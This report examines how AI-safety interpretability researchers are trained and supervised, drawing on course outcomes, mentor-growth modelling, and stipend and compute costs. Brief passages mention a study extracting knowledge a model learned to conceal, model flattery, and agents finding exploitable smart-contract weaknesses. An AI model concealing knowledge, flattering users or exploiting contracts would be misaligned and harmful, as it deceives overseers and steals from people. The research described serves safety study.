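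## Courses and peer groups that use few mentors

Newcomers can learn much of what they need from exercises, each other or a language model, and go to an expert only when these fail. Three organisations have tried this approach. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a course in London where participants work through programming exercises in pairs. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, ran a sprint called REMIX in which many newcomers worked on similar interpretability projects at once. Algoverse's *AI Research Program*, an online programme mostly for students, gives each team a mentor and has a few senior researchers handle the technical side.

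| | ARENA, May–June 2026 | REMIX, winter 2022–23 | Algoverse, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 started, 26 finished | 30 to 50 expected, final number not published | Teams of 3 or 4, total not published |
| Length | 5 weeks, full time | About a month | 12 weeks, 5 to 10 hours a week |
| Selection | Application, coding test, interview | Application, programming tests, interview | Application |
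| Teaching staff | 4 teaching assistants, in rotation | Redwood's researchers, number not published | 1 mentor per team, 7 principal investigators |
| Published outcomes | Self-rated skills, career plans | None | Papers accepted |

Only REMIX was entirely about interpretability. ARENA spends one of its five weeks on it, and Algoverse accepts projects from across machine learning.

### ARENA

A typical day begins with a lecture, and then participants program in pairs. In the interpretability week, they build a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) and reproduce results from well-known papers. Pairs who get stuck call a teaching assistant through Slack. Participants praised the assistants for going over the mathematics repeatedly.

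ARENA doesn't publish a staffing ratio. If two of its four assistants were in the room at a time, there would have been one for every 13 participants, or about three assistant-hours per participant in a 40-hour week. The median MATS scholar got two hours a week from a mentor in winter 2023–24. The course therefore uses a lot of teaching time, but its teachers mainly need to know the exercises.

Participants did put some questions to senior researchers. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was one of the assistants. He and the MATS mentor Arthur Conmy each gave a talk. Participants ate with researchers from other organisations in the same building, and several said they learned a lot about the field that way.

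Participants rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.3 afterwards. Their confidence in identifying circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task, rose from 4.3 to 7.9. However, some said they had covered only about half of the week's material. Nobody tested their skills, so the gains may partly reflect their good mood after a course they had enjoyed.

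Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material equally well alone. The average was 2.4 weeks for the interpretability week and 9.6 weeks for the four taught weeks together. These estimates assume that they would have kept studying. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone.

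Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a result of the course. ARENA does not report how many of its graduates went on to do interpretability research.

Although it needs hardly any mentors, the course still turned away about 94 per cent of its applicants. It had 571, up from about 370 for the previous run, and selected 35, of whom eight could not come. (ARENA reports 30 offers in its summary, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 who started.) Its cohorts have not grown with demand. ARENA 5.0 had 28 participants, ARENA 6.0 had 27 and ARENA 7.0 had 29. ARENA wants to expand but does not explain what has stopped it. It may lack money, teaching assistants or desks, and four participants complained that the office was crowded.

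The exercises are easier to copy. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time Australian course that used parts of ARENA's material on Saturdays. The course admitted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews and ended with three weeks of projects, with support from a teaching assistant.

### REMIX

If 40 newcomers each explain how a model does some task, someone has to check all 40 explanations. Redwood had expected the results of such an effort to be fairly unreliable, because interpretability had no clear standard of evidence. Redwood became more optimistic after developing causal scrubbing, which turns an explanation into a large set of automatic tests.

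Suppose a participant claims that one part of a model supplies the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and that certain other parts are irrelevant. If she is right, replacing the activations in the irrelevant parts with activations from other prompts should not change the answer. If the model stops answering "basketball", her explanation is wrong or incomplete, and she knows this before anyone at Redwood spends time on it. If the answer stays the same, her explanation could still be wrong.

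Participants began with a week of pair programming on a prepared curriculum. They then split their time between doing their own investigations and reading and criticising each other's findings. By default, Redwood's staff chose the problems and directed the research, so participants did not need to arrive with a plan. The tests and other participants could catch many mistakes. This arrangement saves senior researchers' time, because they can choose one family of problems and give it to dozens of people.

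Automatic testing works best when the problems resemble each other and have fairly simple answers. Redwood's researchers had already studied a problem that met neither condition. They had found a circuit that seemed mainly responsible for a simple language task, but removing its influence made surprisingly little difference because other parts of the model changed their behaviour to compensate. The researchers did not know why this happened. A newcomer with the same result would know that her explanation was incomplete, but an automatic test could not help her decide whether to investigate the compensation, ignore it or choose another task.

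Buck Shlegeris of Redwood worried that the tasks studied so far had been unusually easy to explain. When Redwood looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it seemed to find a huge number of small effects, which he suspected was more typical of language models. If so, dozens of projects on easily explained tasks would train people for a kind of problem that is rare in practice.

Redwood hoped that REMIX would produce research, identify people to hire and show whether large collaborative projects work. Redwood does not appear to have published how many people took part, what they did afterwards or how many staff supervised them. REMIX is therefore useful as a design for saving mentor time, but there is no public evidence of how much time it saved or how well the participants learned.

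### Algoverse

Algoverse uses the word "mentor" for a job that is closer to that of a research manager at MATS. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, its mentors don't have to be technical experts. They manage the people and the project, give non-expert feedback on research ideas and comment on conference submissions. Algoverse trains them at the start, gives them a detailed guide and checks in with them every week. Technical expertise comes from the principal investigators. (Algoverse's own website promises students "mentorship from experts", so either the mentors vary or the website is generous.)

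A student whose code fails can ask her three or so teammates or the mentor. If her method may not suit the research question, the mentor can give an opinion or refer the problem to someone more senior. This arrangement depends on a non-expert noticing which problems are serious enough to refer.

In early 2026, Algoverse listed seven principal investigators. Only McDougall, who was also teaching at ARENA, was on an interpretability team. Both programmes need few experts per trainee, but they draw on the same expert for interpretability.

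Algoverse charges students $3,325, though scholarships are available, and its main goal is for them to produce a paper. It reports that conferences and workshops accepted papers from 15 of its 22 teams in fall 2024 and 14 of 20 that winter. Algoverse (2025) later announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted 60 papers by 230 Algoverse students. If the seven principal investigators had shared these papers equally, each would have been responsible for almost nine while also holding a job or doing a PhD elsewhere. These paper counts are not specific to interpretability, and they include workshop papers, which are held to a much lower standard than main conference papers.

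Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed authorship of 113 papers in one year (General, 2026, *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*). Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the papers "a disaster". According to Futurism, he wrote that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year, let alone help to write them.

Zhu told the Guardian, in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say*, that at a minimum he helps review the methods in proposals and comments on full drafts. If that took five hours per paper (a guess), 113 papers would take 565 hours, or about 14 full-time weeks, which is feasible. But the most senior person would then be involved mainly at the beginning and end of a project, while the decisions about which results to believe and when to give up mostly come in between.

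In an online reply to critics, Zhu pointed out that his students' papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's. He also argued that the programme reaches people without access to a university laboratory, and that a large fraction of its projects concern AI safety, including interpretability. Both may be true, but reviewers don't assess what the students learned. Algoverse has not published how many of its students later did research without its help. Zhu distinguishes the paid programme from Algoverse's AI Safety Fellowship, which is free and philanthropically funded. The published results don't show how the fellowship compares.

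### Learning alone, with a language model

Nanda's guide advises newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. They should then spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each, before moving on to sprints of one or two weeks. The guide recommends dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising.

One of his exercises shows why he thinks the field is easy to learn alone. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. She runs them through GPT-2 Small, an old model that needs little computing power, and averages the activations for each set. Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives a "steering vector", which she adds to the activations while GPT-2 writes new text. Then she asks a second language model to rate how happy the text sounds. If the score goes up, the vector works, so she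 can tell whether she has succeeded without asking a mentor. If it doesn't, she may have added too much or too little of the vector, and can try another strength straight away.

When a learner needs help, Nanda suggests trying a language model first. For explanations, she should give it the paper or source code instead of relying on what it remembers. To check her understanding, she can describe a technique in her own words and have the model correct her until no errors remain. Because models tend to flatter, he advises telling the model that someone else wrote the description and that she wants to give them blunt feedback. Models can also criticise a draft, and he considers it a mistake not to use them as a core part of writing research code.

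There is little evidence on how well this works for newcomers. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models. But he chose both groups himself, and he may have become better at choosing scholars.

In ARENA's surveys, participants in the sixth run estimated that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken them 3.5 weeks. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh run and 2.4 in the eighth. Improvements in language models as tutors could explain the decline, but the eighth cohort also had more people with or working towards a PhD, and the material had changed.

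Báo Mới's *Thiếu niên tự học thành chuyên gia AI ở tuổi 17*, a Vietnamese news article, describes an individual success, Chen Guangyu, a teenager from Shenzhen who learned machine learning largely by questioning Google's Gemini about technical papers. In May 2025 he published an analysis of a component of language models, which the researcher Yang Songlin noticed. This led to an internship at a start-up, and that November he joined the AI company Moonshot AI at 16. He doesn't work on interpretability, and news articles rarely cover teenagers who tried the same thing and gave up. Even he relied mainly on the chatbot only until researchers noticed him and began to help.

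No one appears to have compared newcomers who use a language model with similar newcomers who don't, or with similar newcomers who have a mentor instead. The models have improved since Nanda wrote his guide, so the advice may work better now than the evidence suggests.

### What the exercises leave out

An exercise has an answer, and whoever wrote it has already decided that the question is worth asking. The steering exercise can teach a newcomer to build a vector and notice when it fails, but it can't teach her the research taste to judge whether the field needs another paper on steering vectors.

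ARENA's participants ran into this limit in the week on evaluations, in which they design tests of what language models can do. They rated their progress highly, but often complained that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Participants can see whether a program that builds a transformer runs, but a badly designed evaluation still runs and produces a number, so they get no such signal that something is wrong.

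Short projects help with this to some extent. Someone who spends four weeks on two-day projects chooses a problem ten times, far more often than in a mentored programme. She will soon learn which of her ideas are too big or too vague to test, but she is less likely to learn whether anyone else would care about the results, because small projects rarely get far enough for other researchers to respond. The project week at the end of ARENA allows time for perhaps one or two attempts.

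Peers and language models can both ask whether there is another explanation for a result, but it is hard to know which of their objections matter. A language model may give a novice better suggestions than she could have thought of, mixed with poor ones that she can't yet recognise as poor. Nanda also observes that newcomers often become convinced of their research ideas well before they can tell a bad idea from a good one. A partner at the same stage may share that conviction.

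Nanda advises beginners to cheat at first by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. This lets them practise the rest of the research process, but it only postpones the need for an expert's judgement. He admits that he isn't sure how to teach experimental design except through experience.

### Do courses shorten the queue for mentors?

If a programme has 30 mentored places and 100 qualified applicants, a course that prepares another 20 applicants raises the number of refusals from 70 to 90 and leaves the cohort at 30 scholars. The cohort may well be better, since mentors have more people to choose from.

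ARENA's three runs between September 2025 and June 2026 had 82 participants. In the latest run, nine of 26 said interpretability was their favourite part. If a third of the 82 applied to MATS's interpretability streams, they would be about 27 of the 604 applicants for summer 2026, or less than 5 per cent. They could still be a large share of the top applicants, because the streams ranked only 41.

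Courses also steer people towards mentors. A speaker from MATS gave one of the two careers talks in ARENA's final week, and Nanda's guide invites readers to apply to his stream. Some people may already have had a mentor before they took a course, but lacked technical skills. Eight of ARENA's latest participants came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

Courses could save mentors time by teaching scholars the standard techniques beforehand. Suppose an untrained scholar would spend three of her 12 weekly meetings with a mentor on technique. If a course has already covered this, the mentor can use all 12 for research decisions, or perhaps skip three and see someone else. Nobody has published figures on whether mentors spend fewer hours on people who have taken a course.

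Some people who take or teach these courses go on to support others. One ARENA teaching assistant later became a research manager at MATS and wrote *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*. Former ARENA participants who now work in AI safety also give current participants individual career advice. This increases the number of people who can teach techniques or keep a project on schedule, though only a few will become mentors who can judge the research.

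Courses take some expert time too. When McDougall writes new exercises for ARENA, he isn't supervising a project. But every later cohort and people studying alone can use the exercises, while an hour of supervision helps only the two or three people in the meeting. Writing exercises is therefore probably the better use of an expert's time as long as newcomers lack technical skills. Once many of them have those skills and are waiting for someone to judge their ideas, supervision may be more useful.

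## Supervision after training: hiring teams and new mentors

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people, about a third of the roughly 50 full-time positions it thought existed in the field. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team called managers the most important people it was trying to hire, because it expected management capacity to limit its growth. A trainee who has finished a programme can therefore face a shortage of supervision again, because an employer with the money to hire her may have nobody with time to supervise her.

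### Managers at Anthropic

The team had hired ten people in 2023. If all ten were still there, at most seven of its 17 members had joined earlier, so it had few experienced people to promote. It wanted managers who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed running projects and believed in its agenda, but found them hard to get. MATS staff estimated that year that one more manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. On that estimate, two more managers could have allowed the team to double.

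Managing a team is different from mentoring its research. In a job advertisement from the same month, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic explained that leading a larger team takes more kinds of expertise than one person can sustain. It therefore pairs a technical lead with a manager, who by default looks after people and projects. Mentors and research managers at MATS divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic lacked managers in 2024, which is weaker evidence about whether it had enough people with research taste. But the two shortages are connected, because a technical lead without a manager has to spend time on planning and performance reviews that she could have spent on results.

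By 2026 the shortage seems to have eased. In January, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* said that the team had no open manager posts but was adding engineers and scientists, and Anthropic was still telling applicants this in June. If a lack of managers had still been limiting the team, it would probably have looked for managers first. It may have promoted its own researchers instead, which would solve the problem but leave them less time for research.

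The January advertisement listed a salary of $340,000 to $425,000, more than twice what MATS pays research managers in Berkeley. Applicants needed at least two to five years' experience leading technical teams, while familiarity with interpretability was only a bonus. A company that can pay this much can recruit managers from the whole technology industry, but it has far fewer places to find someone who can tell whether an interpretability result is wrong.

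### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS selected these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. The study covers AI safety as a whole, not interpretability specifically. It is qualitative, and Teichman summarises his impressions without saying how many people held each view. MATS trains researchers for these employers and asks for donations at the end of the write-up, so it has an interest in showing that employers need programmes like its own.

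A major bottleneck at technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, even where there was money to hire. Supervision gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, so employers look for recruits who need very little of it, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately.

Suppose a team has money for four hires, and its senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision. A newcomer needs four hours and an experienced researcher needs one. The team can hire two newcomers and leave half its money unspent, or hire four experienced people and have four hours left over. It could also hire three experienced people and one newcomer, but it has little reason to unless the newcomer is unusually promising.

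It is sensible for each team to prefer experienced hires, but somebody has to train them. An employer that spends a year training a newcomer may lose her to a competitor, which then benefits from training it didn't provide. Fellowships partly solve this problem. Through MATS, for example, a researcher can supervise someone her own employer would not hire yet.

A team may be selective because its headcount is limited, even if it has enough supervisors. Some larger organisations in the interviews clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. A team with two permitted posts and 200 applicants will pick people who need little help, even if its senior staff have time to supervise. Teichman found this less common than the shortage of supervisors, though without counts it is hard to say by how much.

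Because a bad hire uses up so much supervision, employers rely heavily on people they trust. They learned more from working with a candidate, or from a respected colleague who had, than from interviews, credentials or even publications. In a MATS survey of former scholars from the third quarter of 2025, 21 of the 123 respondents named a reference from their mentor among the ways the programme had helped them, and 32 named better research or technical skills. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful scholars.

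A mentor's recommendation also has limits. Some employers wanted longer trials because, they said, three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four to five times as many candidates. But a four-week trial is a third as long as a 12-week project, so with the same mentor hours a programme could assess only three times as many people unless each got less attention. Shorter trials would help employers find people who are already independent, but would leave less time to help others become independent.

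### From scholar to supervisor

Arthur Conmy graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2022 and joined Redwood Research, where he co-wrote a well-known paper on a circuit in GPT-2 Small. In 2023 he became a MATS scholar and worked with Nanda. That July he received $52,000 for another six months of research with Nanda. The grantmakers explain in *Arthur Conmy* that they were impressed by his earlier papers and by Nanda's success in mentoring other junior researchers. Conmy joined Google DeepMind before the end of the year.

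The papers Conmy lists on his website suggest that he was soon supervising others. He is the last author, usually the supervisor, on several from 2024. In June and October 2025 he published research he had led through MATS, according to an older version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. One paper was about which steps in a model's written reasoning matter for its answer, and the other was an attempt to extract knowledge that a model had learned to conceal. By June 2026 he described his main job as training Google's Gemini models to be better aligned, and referred to his interpretability work in the past tense. The current version of *Arthur Conmy* places him at Anthropic, and he still runs an interpretability stream.

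Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne, then did independent interpretability research. Nanda mentored him in the winter 2023–24 cohort. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Bloom supervised a paper later in 2024 at LASR, a research programme in London. The paper was about flaws in sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler parts. Bloom also co-founded Decode Research, which built infrastructure for AI safety researchers. He now heads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which in May 2026 was advertising for scientists and engineers to join the team.

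Both men were supervising research within about a year of being scholars. But Conmy had co-written an influential paper before he met Nanda, and Bloom had done research on his own. Their careers show how quickly people who already have research experience can become mentors. A newcomer who learns to program in order to apply would presumably need longer.

New mentors often begin in smaller or less selective settings than MATS. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* says that Nina Panickssery, a scholar in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups at MATS and at SPAR, a part-time research programme. Other scholars start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a scholar in winter 2022–23, published interpretability research and now runs Apollo Research. Apollo contributes about as much to training mentors as any stream does, since it employs researchers who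 may later supervise. MATS says that 10 per cent of scholars who finished before 2025 have co-founded safety or security start-ups that are still active. Founders create jobs, but they need supervisors to fill some of them and may have little time to supervise.

MATS or the field knows these people by name because they did well. Nanda's totals are more representative of one stream. Of the 50 junior researchers he had mentored by August 2025, seven worked on interpretability at frontier AI companies, including Conmy, who led a team. Another two, one of them presumably Bloom, led research teams at AISI. At least three of the 50, or 6 per cent, were therefore leading teams. If all nine supervised someone, the share would be 18 per cent. The real share could be outside this range, because others may supervise at universities or start-ups, and many of the 50 had only just finished.

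### How fast mentors could multiply

A small model shows how much depends on this share. The mentors available next year are this year's mentors, minus those who leave, plus earlier scholars who are now ready to supervise:

M(t + 1) = M(t) − d × M(t) + c × r × M(t + 1 − L)

M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, and d is the share who leave each year. Each mentor trains r scholars a year, and a share c of those scholars become mentors, which takes them L years.

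As an illustration, let a field start with 20 mentors who each train three scholars a year, and let 10 per cent of mentors leave annually. Nobody trained scholars before year 0. If 15 per cent of scholars become mentors after two years, the first two steps are:

Year 1: 20 − 2 = 18

Year 2: 18 − 1.8 + 0.15 × 3 × 20 = 25.2

The table shows results for conversion rates of 5 and 15 per cent, which are close to the two shares from Nanda's stream. All the inputs are assumptions, so the table is not a forecast for interpretability.

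| Scholars who become mentors | Delay | Mentors in year 5 | Mentors in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 22 | 27 |
| 5% | 3 years | 19 | 23 |
| 15% | 2 years | 49 | 154 |
| 15% | 3 years | 34 | 88 |

At the lower rate, the field trains hundreds of people in ten years but ends up with hardly more mentors than it had at the start. At the higher rate, the number of mentors grows at least fourfold, and an extra year of delay cuts the total by more than two fifths.

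The number of scholars per mentor matters just as much. The number of mentors grows in the long run only if c × r is greater than d, meaning that mentors produce new mentors faster than mentors leave. With a conversion rate of 5 per cent, this requires more than two scholars per mentor a year. MATS planned 1.2 scholars per mentor for summer 2026. If every mentor took part only once a year, that would produce 0.06 new mentors per mentor a year, while 0.10 per mentor left. With a conversion rate of 15 per cent and a two-year delay, the number of mentors would grow by only about 7 per cent a year, compared with 26 per cent if each mentor trained three scholars a year.

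Taking more scholars does not help if too few of them learn to work without supervision. Suppose each mentor trains six scholars a year instead of three, and the share who become mentors drops from 15 to 5 per cent because each scholar gets less attention. Each mentor then produces 0.30 new mentors a year instead of 0.45, and long-run growth falls from 26 to 16 per cent.

The conversion rate probably falls at some point as the number of scholars grows, but nobody has measured this. In a 2024 MATS survey of former scholars, the mentors who had given them less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Less experienced mentors are also a problem for the model, which treats a first-time mentor the same as someone who has supervised 50 people. A field that relies on recent graduates as mentors may have a lower conversion rate for a few years.

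The model also leaves out people who learned to do research elsewhere. Training alone can hardly explain how MATS went from 15 mentors in summer 2023 to a planned 100 three years later. A MATS survey reached 72 former scholars from its first four programmes, 46 per cent of the total, which implies about 157 scholars. Adding the 63 from winter 2023–24 gives about 220 people who had at least two years to become mentors. Almost two fifths of them would have had to return to MATS as mentors to supply the additional 85. Some did, but many of the new mentors must have come from companies, universities and other programmes.

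If five experienced researchers a year joined the model's field from outside, the first row of the table would end with 81 mentors instead of 27. This would help more than doubling the conversion rate, and without the two-year delay. It's unclear whether interpretability could find five such people a year, since a machine learning researcher from another area may need time to learn which interpretability results are reliable.

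The model assumes that programmes use every mentor they have. MATS did not use all 87 of its mentor candidates for winter 2024–25, so training more mentors would not always have led to larger cohorts.

### AI tools and the value of judgement

Language models could ease a shortage of supervisors by doing some of their work, or make it worse by producing more results for them to judge. Teichman's interviewees leaned towards the second view. Some teams at frontier AI companies told him that the way they work had changed completely in three years, and teams were moving to agents that write whole features of a program without help. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices bad design in the code and asks for a better one, while juniors often accept the code, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

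MATS infers that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. Most of the technical organisations also expected that within two years they would place more value on people who can open up new lines of research. At the time of these forecasts, however, the organisations mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked but thought they were right in direction.

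A weekly meeting illustrates the worry about judgement. Suppose a scholar used to run one experiment a week and can now run five with an agent. If she brings all five to a half-hour meeting, each gets six minutes instead of 30. Picking the most informative one beforehand would take the research taste she is there to learn.

Two of Conmy's 2026 papers suggest that software can take over parts of a supervised project. One is about automatically finding biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The other reports that simple methods based on a language model are competitive at model diffing (working out how two models differ). A scholar might once have spent weeks on either search. Somebody still has to decide which biases or differences matter, and neither paper shows that an agent could run a whole interpretability project.

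A December 2025 project by scholars from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship gives a clearer idea of what agents can do alone. The scholars tested them on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In a simulation, two agents searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known weaknesses, and both found two exploitable weaknesses. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, or about $1.22 per contract. Newer models have come out since, so agents can probably do more.

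But an agent can check its own attack on a contract, because the attack either gets the money or doesn't. The researchers who edited a model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also had a test, and the edited model passed it, but a different test showed that their explanation was probably wrong. Agents should help most where a test reliably shows whether the work is right, and supervisors should help most elsewhere. This division can change as researchers find better tests or as models get better at proposing alternative explanations.

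Conmy's own selection criteria fit the forecasts less well. For his 2026 stream, he looks above all for people who execute fast. He also values a sense of which next steps are right, but he likes to be closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A mentor who provides the judgement himself may still want scholars who work fast. Applicants may also differ widely in how fast they can work with agents.

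Agents could reduce the supply of future mentors even if they never replace a mentor. Some senior researchers take scholars partly because the scholars get research done. If an agent can run the same experiments for a few dollars, and the mentor doesn't have to give it career advice, these researchers may take fewer scholars. In the growth model with a 5 per cent conversion rate, going from three scholars per mentor to one and a half would turn slow growth into decline.

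Faster testing could instead raise the conversion rate. A scholar who can test five ideas in the time she once needed for one will find out sooner which of them fail. If this makes her independent in two years rather than three, or more likely to become independent at all, the number of mentors could grow faster even if each one supervised fewer scholars. She would gain least in learning to choose problems, because feedback on that would still be slow.

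## What stipends and compute cost beside mentor time

Scholars need computing power for their experiments and an income while they learn. Either expense could keep a programme small even if its mentors had spare time. In early 2026, MATS budgeted nearly as much per scholar each week for compute as for the stipend. Judging by an older survey of mentors, two hours of supervision were worth about as much as a week of either.

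### What MATS pays per scholar

A scholar who took part from January to March 2026 wrote that MATS budgeted $1,000 of compute per scholar per week, and later added that this would rise to $2,000 for the summer cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. The scholar and a teammate, who were training models, asked for $3,000 on top of their joint 12-week allowance of $24,000. A few others used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and spent more than $40,000 in three months. Before the programme, the scholar had expected to be able to pay for such experiments out of a salary, but no longer thought so. The scholar admitted that the team could have been more frugal.

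The $2,000 doesn't match the $1,000 a week ($12,000 over 12 weeks) that MATS advertised for summer 2026. MATS may have doubled the budget after advertising it. For autumn 2026, MATS offered a budget of $8,000 a month, which is $2,000 a week if a month counts as four weeks. MATS seems to count months that way, because it lists the winter 2027 stipend as $6,400 a month in its call for applications and $1,600 a week in its FAQ.

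| MATS cohort | Stipend per week | Compute per week |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $1,250 | $1,000 advertised, $2,000 according to the scholar |
| Autumn 2026 | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | $1,600 | up to $4,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | $1,600 | up to $2,000 |

The advertised compute budget for technical scholars has quadrupled within three cohorts, while the stipend has risen by 28 per cent. A scholar who used the whole winter 2027 allowance would spend $48,000 in 12 weeks. That would cover projects like the expensive ones of early 2026 and is more than the entire cost of an additional scholar, which Kidd put at $35,000 in late 2024.

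The increase is also some evidence that MATS isn't turning people away mainly for lack of money. The extra $36,000 per technical scholar would have paid for about one more place at the 2024 price, and a programme short mainly of money would probably have bought places with it. But the $4,000 is a maximum, MATS doesn't publish what scholars actually spend, and some of the money may come from donors who will only pay for compute.

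### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its researchers mentor people from outside the company. For the 2025 pilot, it planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and offered each a stipend of $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 a month for compute, human data and other research costs. The fellowship now lasts four months. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic raised the stipend to $3,850 a week in the United States and the compute budget to about $15,000 a month, or roughly $3,500 a week.

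That stipend is about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026, but MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic offers benefits and a shared workspace. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them, whereas MATS helps foreign scholars get a US visa.

Supervision looks much the same in both programmes. Anthropic's pilot fellows got project ideas, weekly research meetings and discussions on Slack. Mentors now pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Anthropic does not say how many hours this takes. MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week, and in summer 2026 most streams that gave a figure promised about that. But MATS says two to three hours a week were not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of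 how networks behave. Anthropic's higher spending therefore gives fellows a better income and more experiments, but not obviously more of a mentor's time.

More than 200 fellows have taken part in Anthropic's fellows programme since early 2025, across all of its safety research. So a company with enough money can expand a mentored programme quickly. But some of its mentors already supervised newcomers elsewhere. Ethan Perez and Nina Panickssery, two of the 15 potential mentors Anthropic named for the 2026 cohorts, have both mentored at MATS, and an hour that either spends with an Anthropic fellow is not available to a MATS scholar. However, an employer can let its researchers mentor during working hours, which may create supervision that an outside non-profit could not have bought.

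In its latest announcement, Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35 per cent later joined the company full time. The earlier advertisement said that over 80 per cent had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received an offer. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that quality fell as the programme grew, because not every paper gets published, not everyone accepts an offer, and the newest fellows have had little time to publish or join.

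### Cheap experiments and costly ones

An interpretability experiment is usually cheap if the researcher only reads or changes the activations of a small model that someone else has trained. For example, to find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, she runs a few short prompts repeatedly, and each run takes seconds.

A full study can be affordable too. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The experiments took 250 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or about two and a half days on four processors. Finding the relevant circuits took ten of those hours, and the other 240 were spent changing groups of features inside the model to measure their influence. MATS's $1,000 a week would have covered the experiments at any rental price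 up to $4 per GPU-hour. Such totals may leave out failed experiments, and the winter 2026 scholar wished papers would report the compute for those too.

The planning study used ready-made sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Training one is manageable. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it took about 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor, and testing took ten minutes.

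The cost rises steeply when researchers want autoencoders for every layer of several models, in different sizes. The set described in *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens (short pieces of text). This took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. By the usual estimate, GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth is 6 × 10²². An A100 that manages 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take:

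6 × 10²² ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 139,000 hours

At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $280,000, or 23 times the compute budget MATS advertised per scholar for summer 2026.

Storage is another obstacle. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers a model from Meta, reports that a token takes up two bytes as text but about 8,000 bytes as activations. Four billion tokens of text would fit on a memory stick, but their activations fill about 33 terabytes. The Gemma Scope team saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20,000 terabytes) to disk. The Llama Scope team instead had the language model fill a temporary store with activations, which the autoencoders drew from in random order. The model refilled the store whenever half of it was used up. This takes less disk space, but somebody has to build and maintain the system.

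Once a company or laboratory has trained and released such a set, others can use it with little compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested ready-made autoencoders for Gemma, Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models, including the newer sets Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope. The tests used at most 150,000 activations. Training just one of the original Gemma Scope autoencoders took activations from at least four billion tokens, about 27,000 times as many.

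Nanda advises newcomers to learn to use sparse autoencoders and not to bother training them. In 2025 he also thought the field had published too many small improvements to the technique. If he is right, a trainee who can't afford to train a large set of autoencoders isn't missing the best problems.

Supervision can also save compute. The winter 2026 scholar sometimes learned at the weekly meeting that a full day's work had gone into an experiment that could not have worked. A mentor who had seen the plan the day before could have saved the day's work and the processor time.

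### Private models

Some experiments are impossible at any compute budget. Companies usually sell access to their most capable models through an interface that returns text but not activations, so a researcher can't read or overwrite the activations. She can do both with an open model, because she can download its parameters.

Access matters most when the question is about a particular closed model, for example whether a method for detecting lies works on a company's newest system, or at which stage of training an unwanted behaviour appeared. A company employee has to run the experiment or get permission for the trainee to run it. If that employee is the trainee's mentor, this also takes mentor time.

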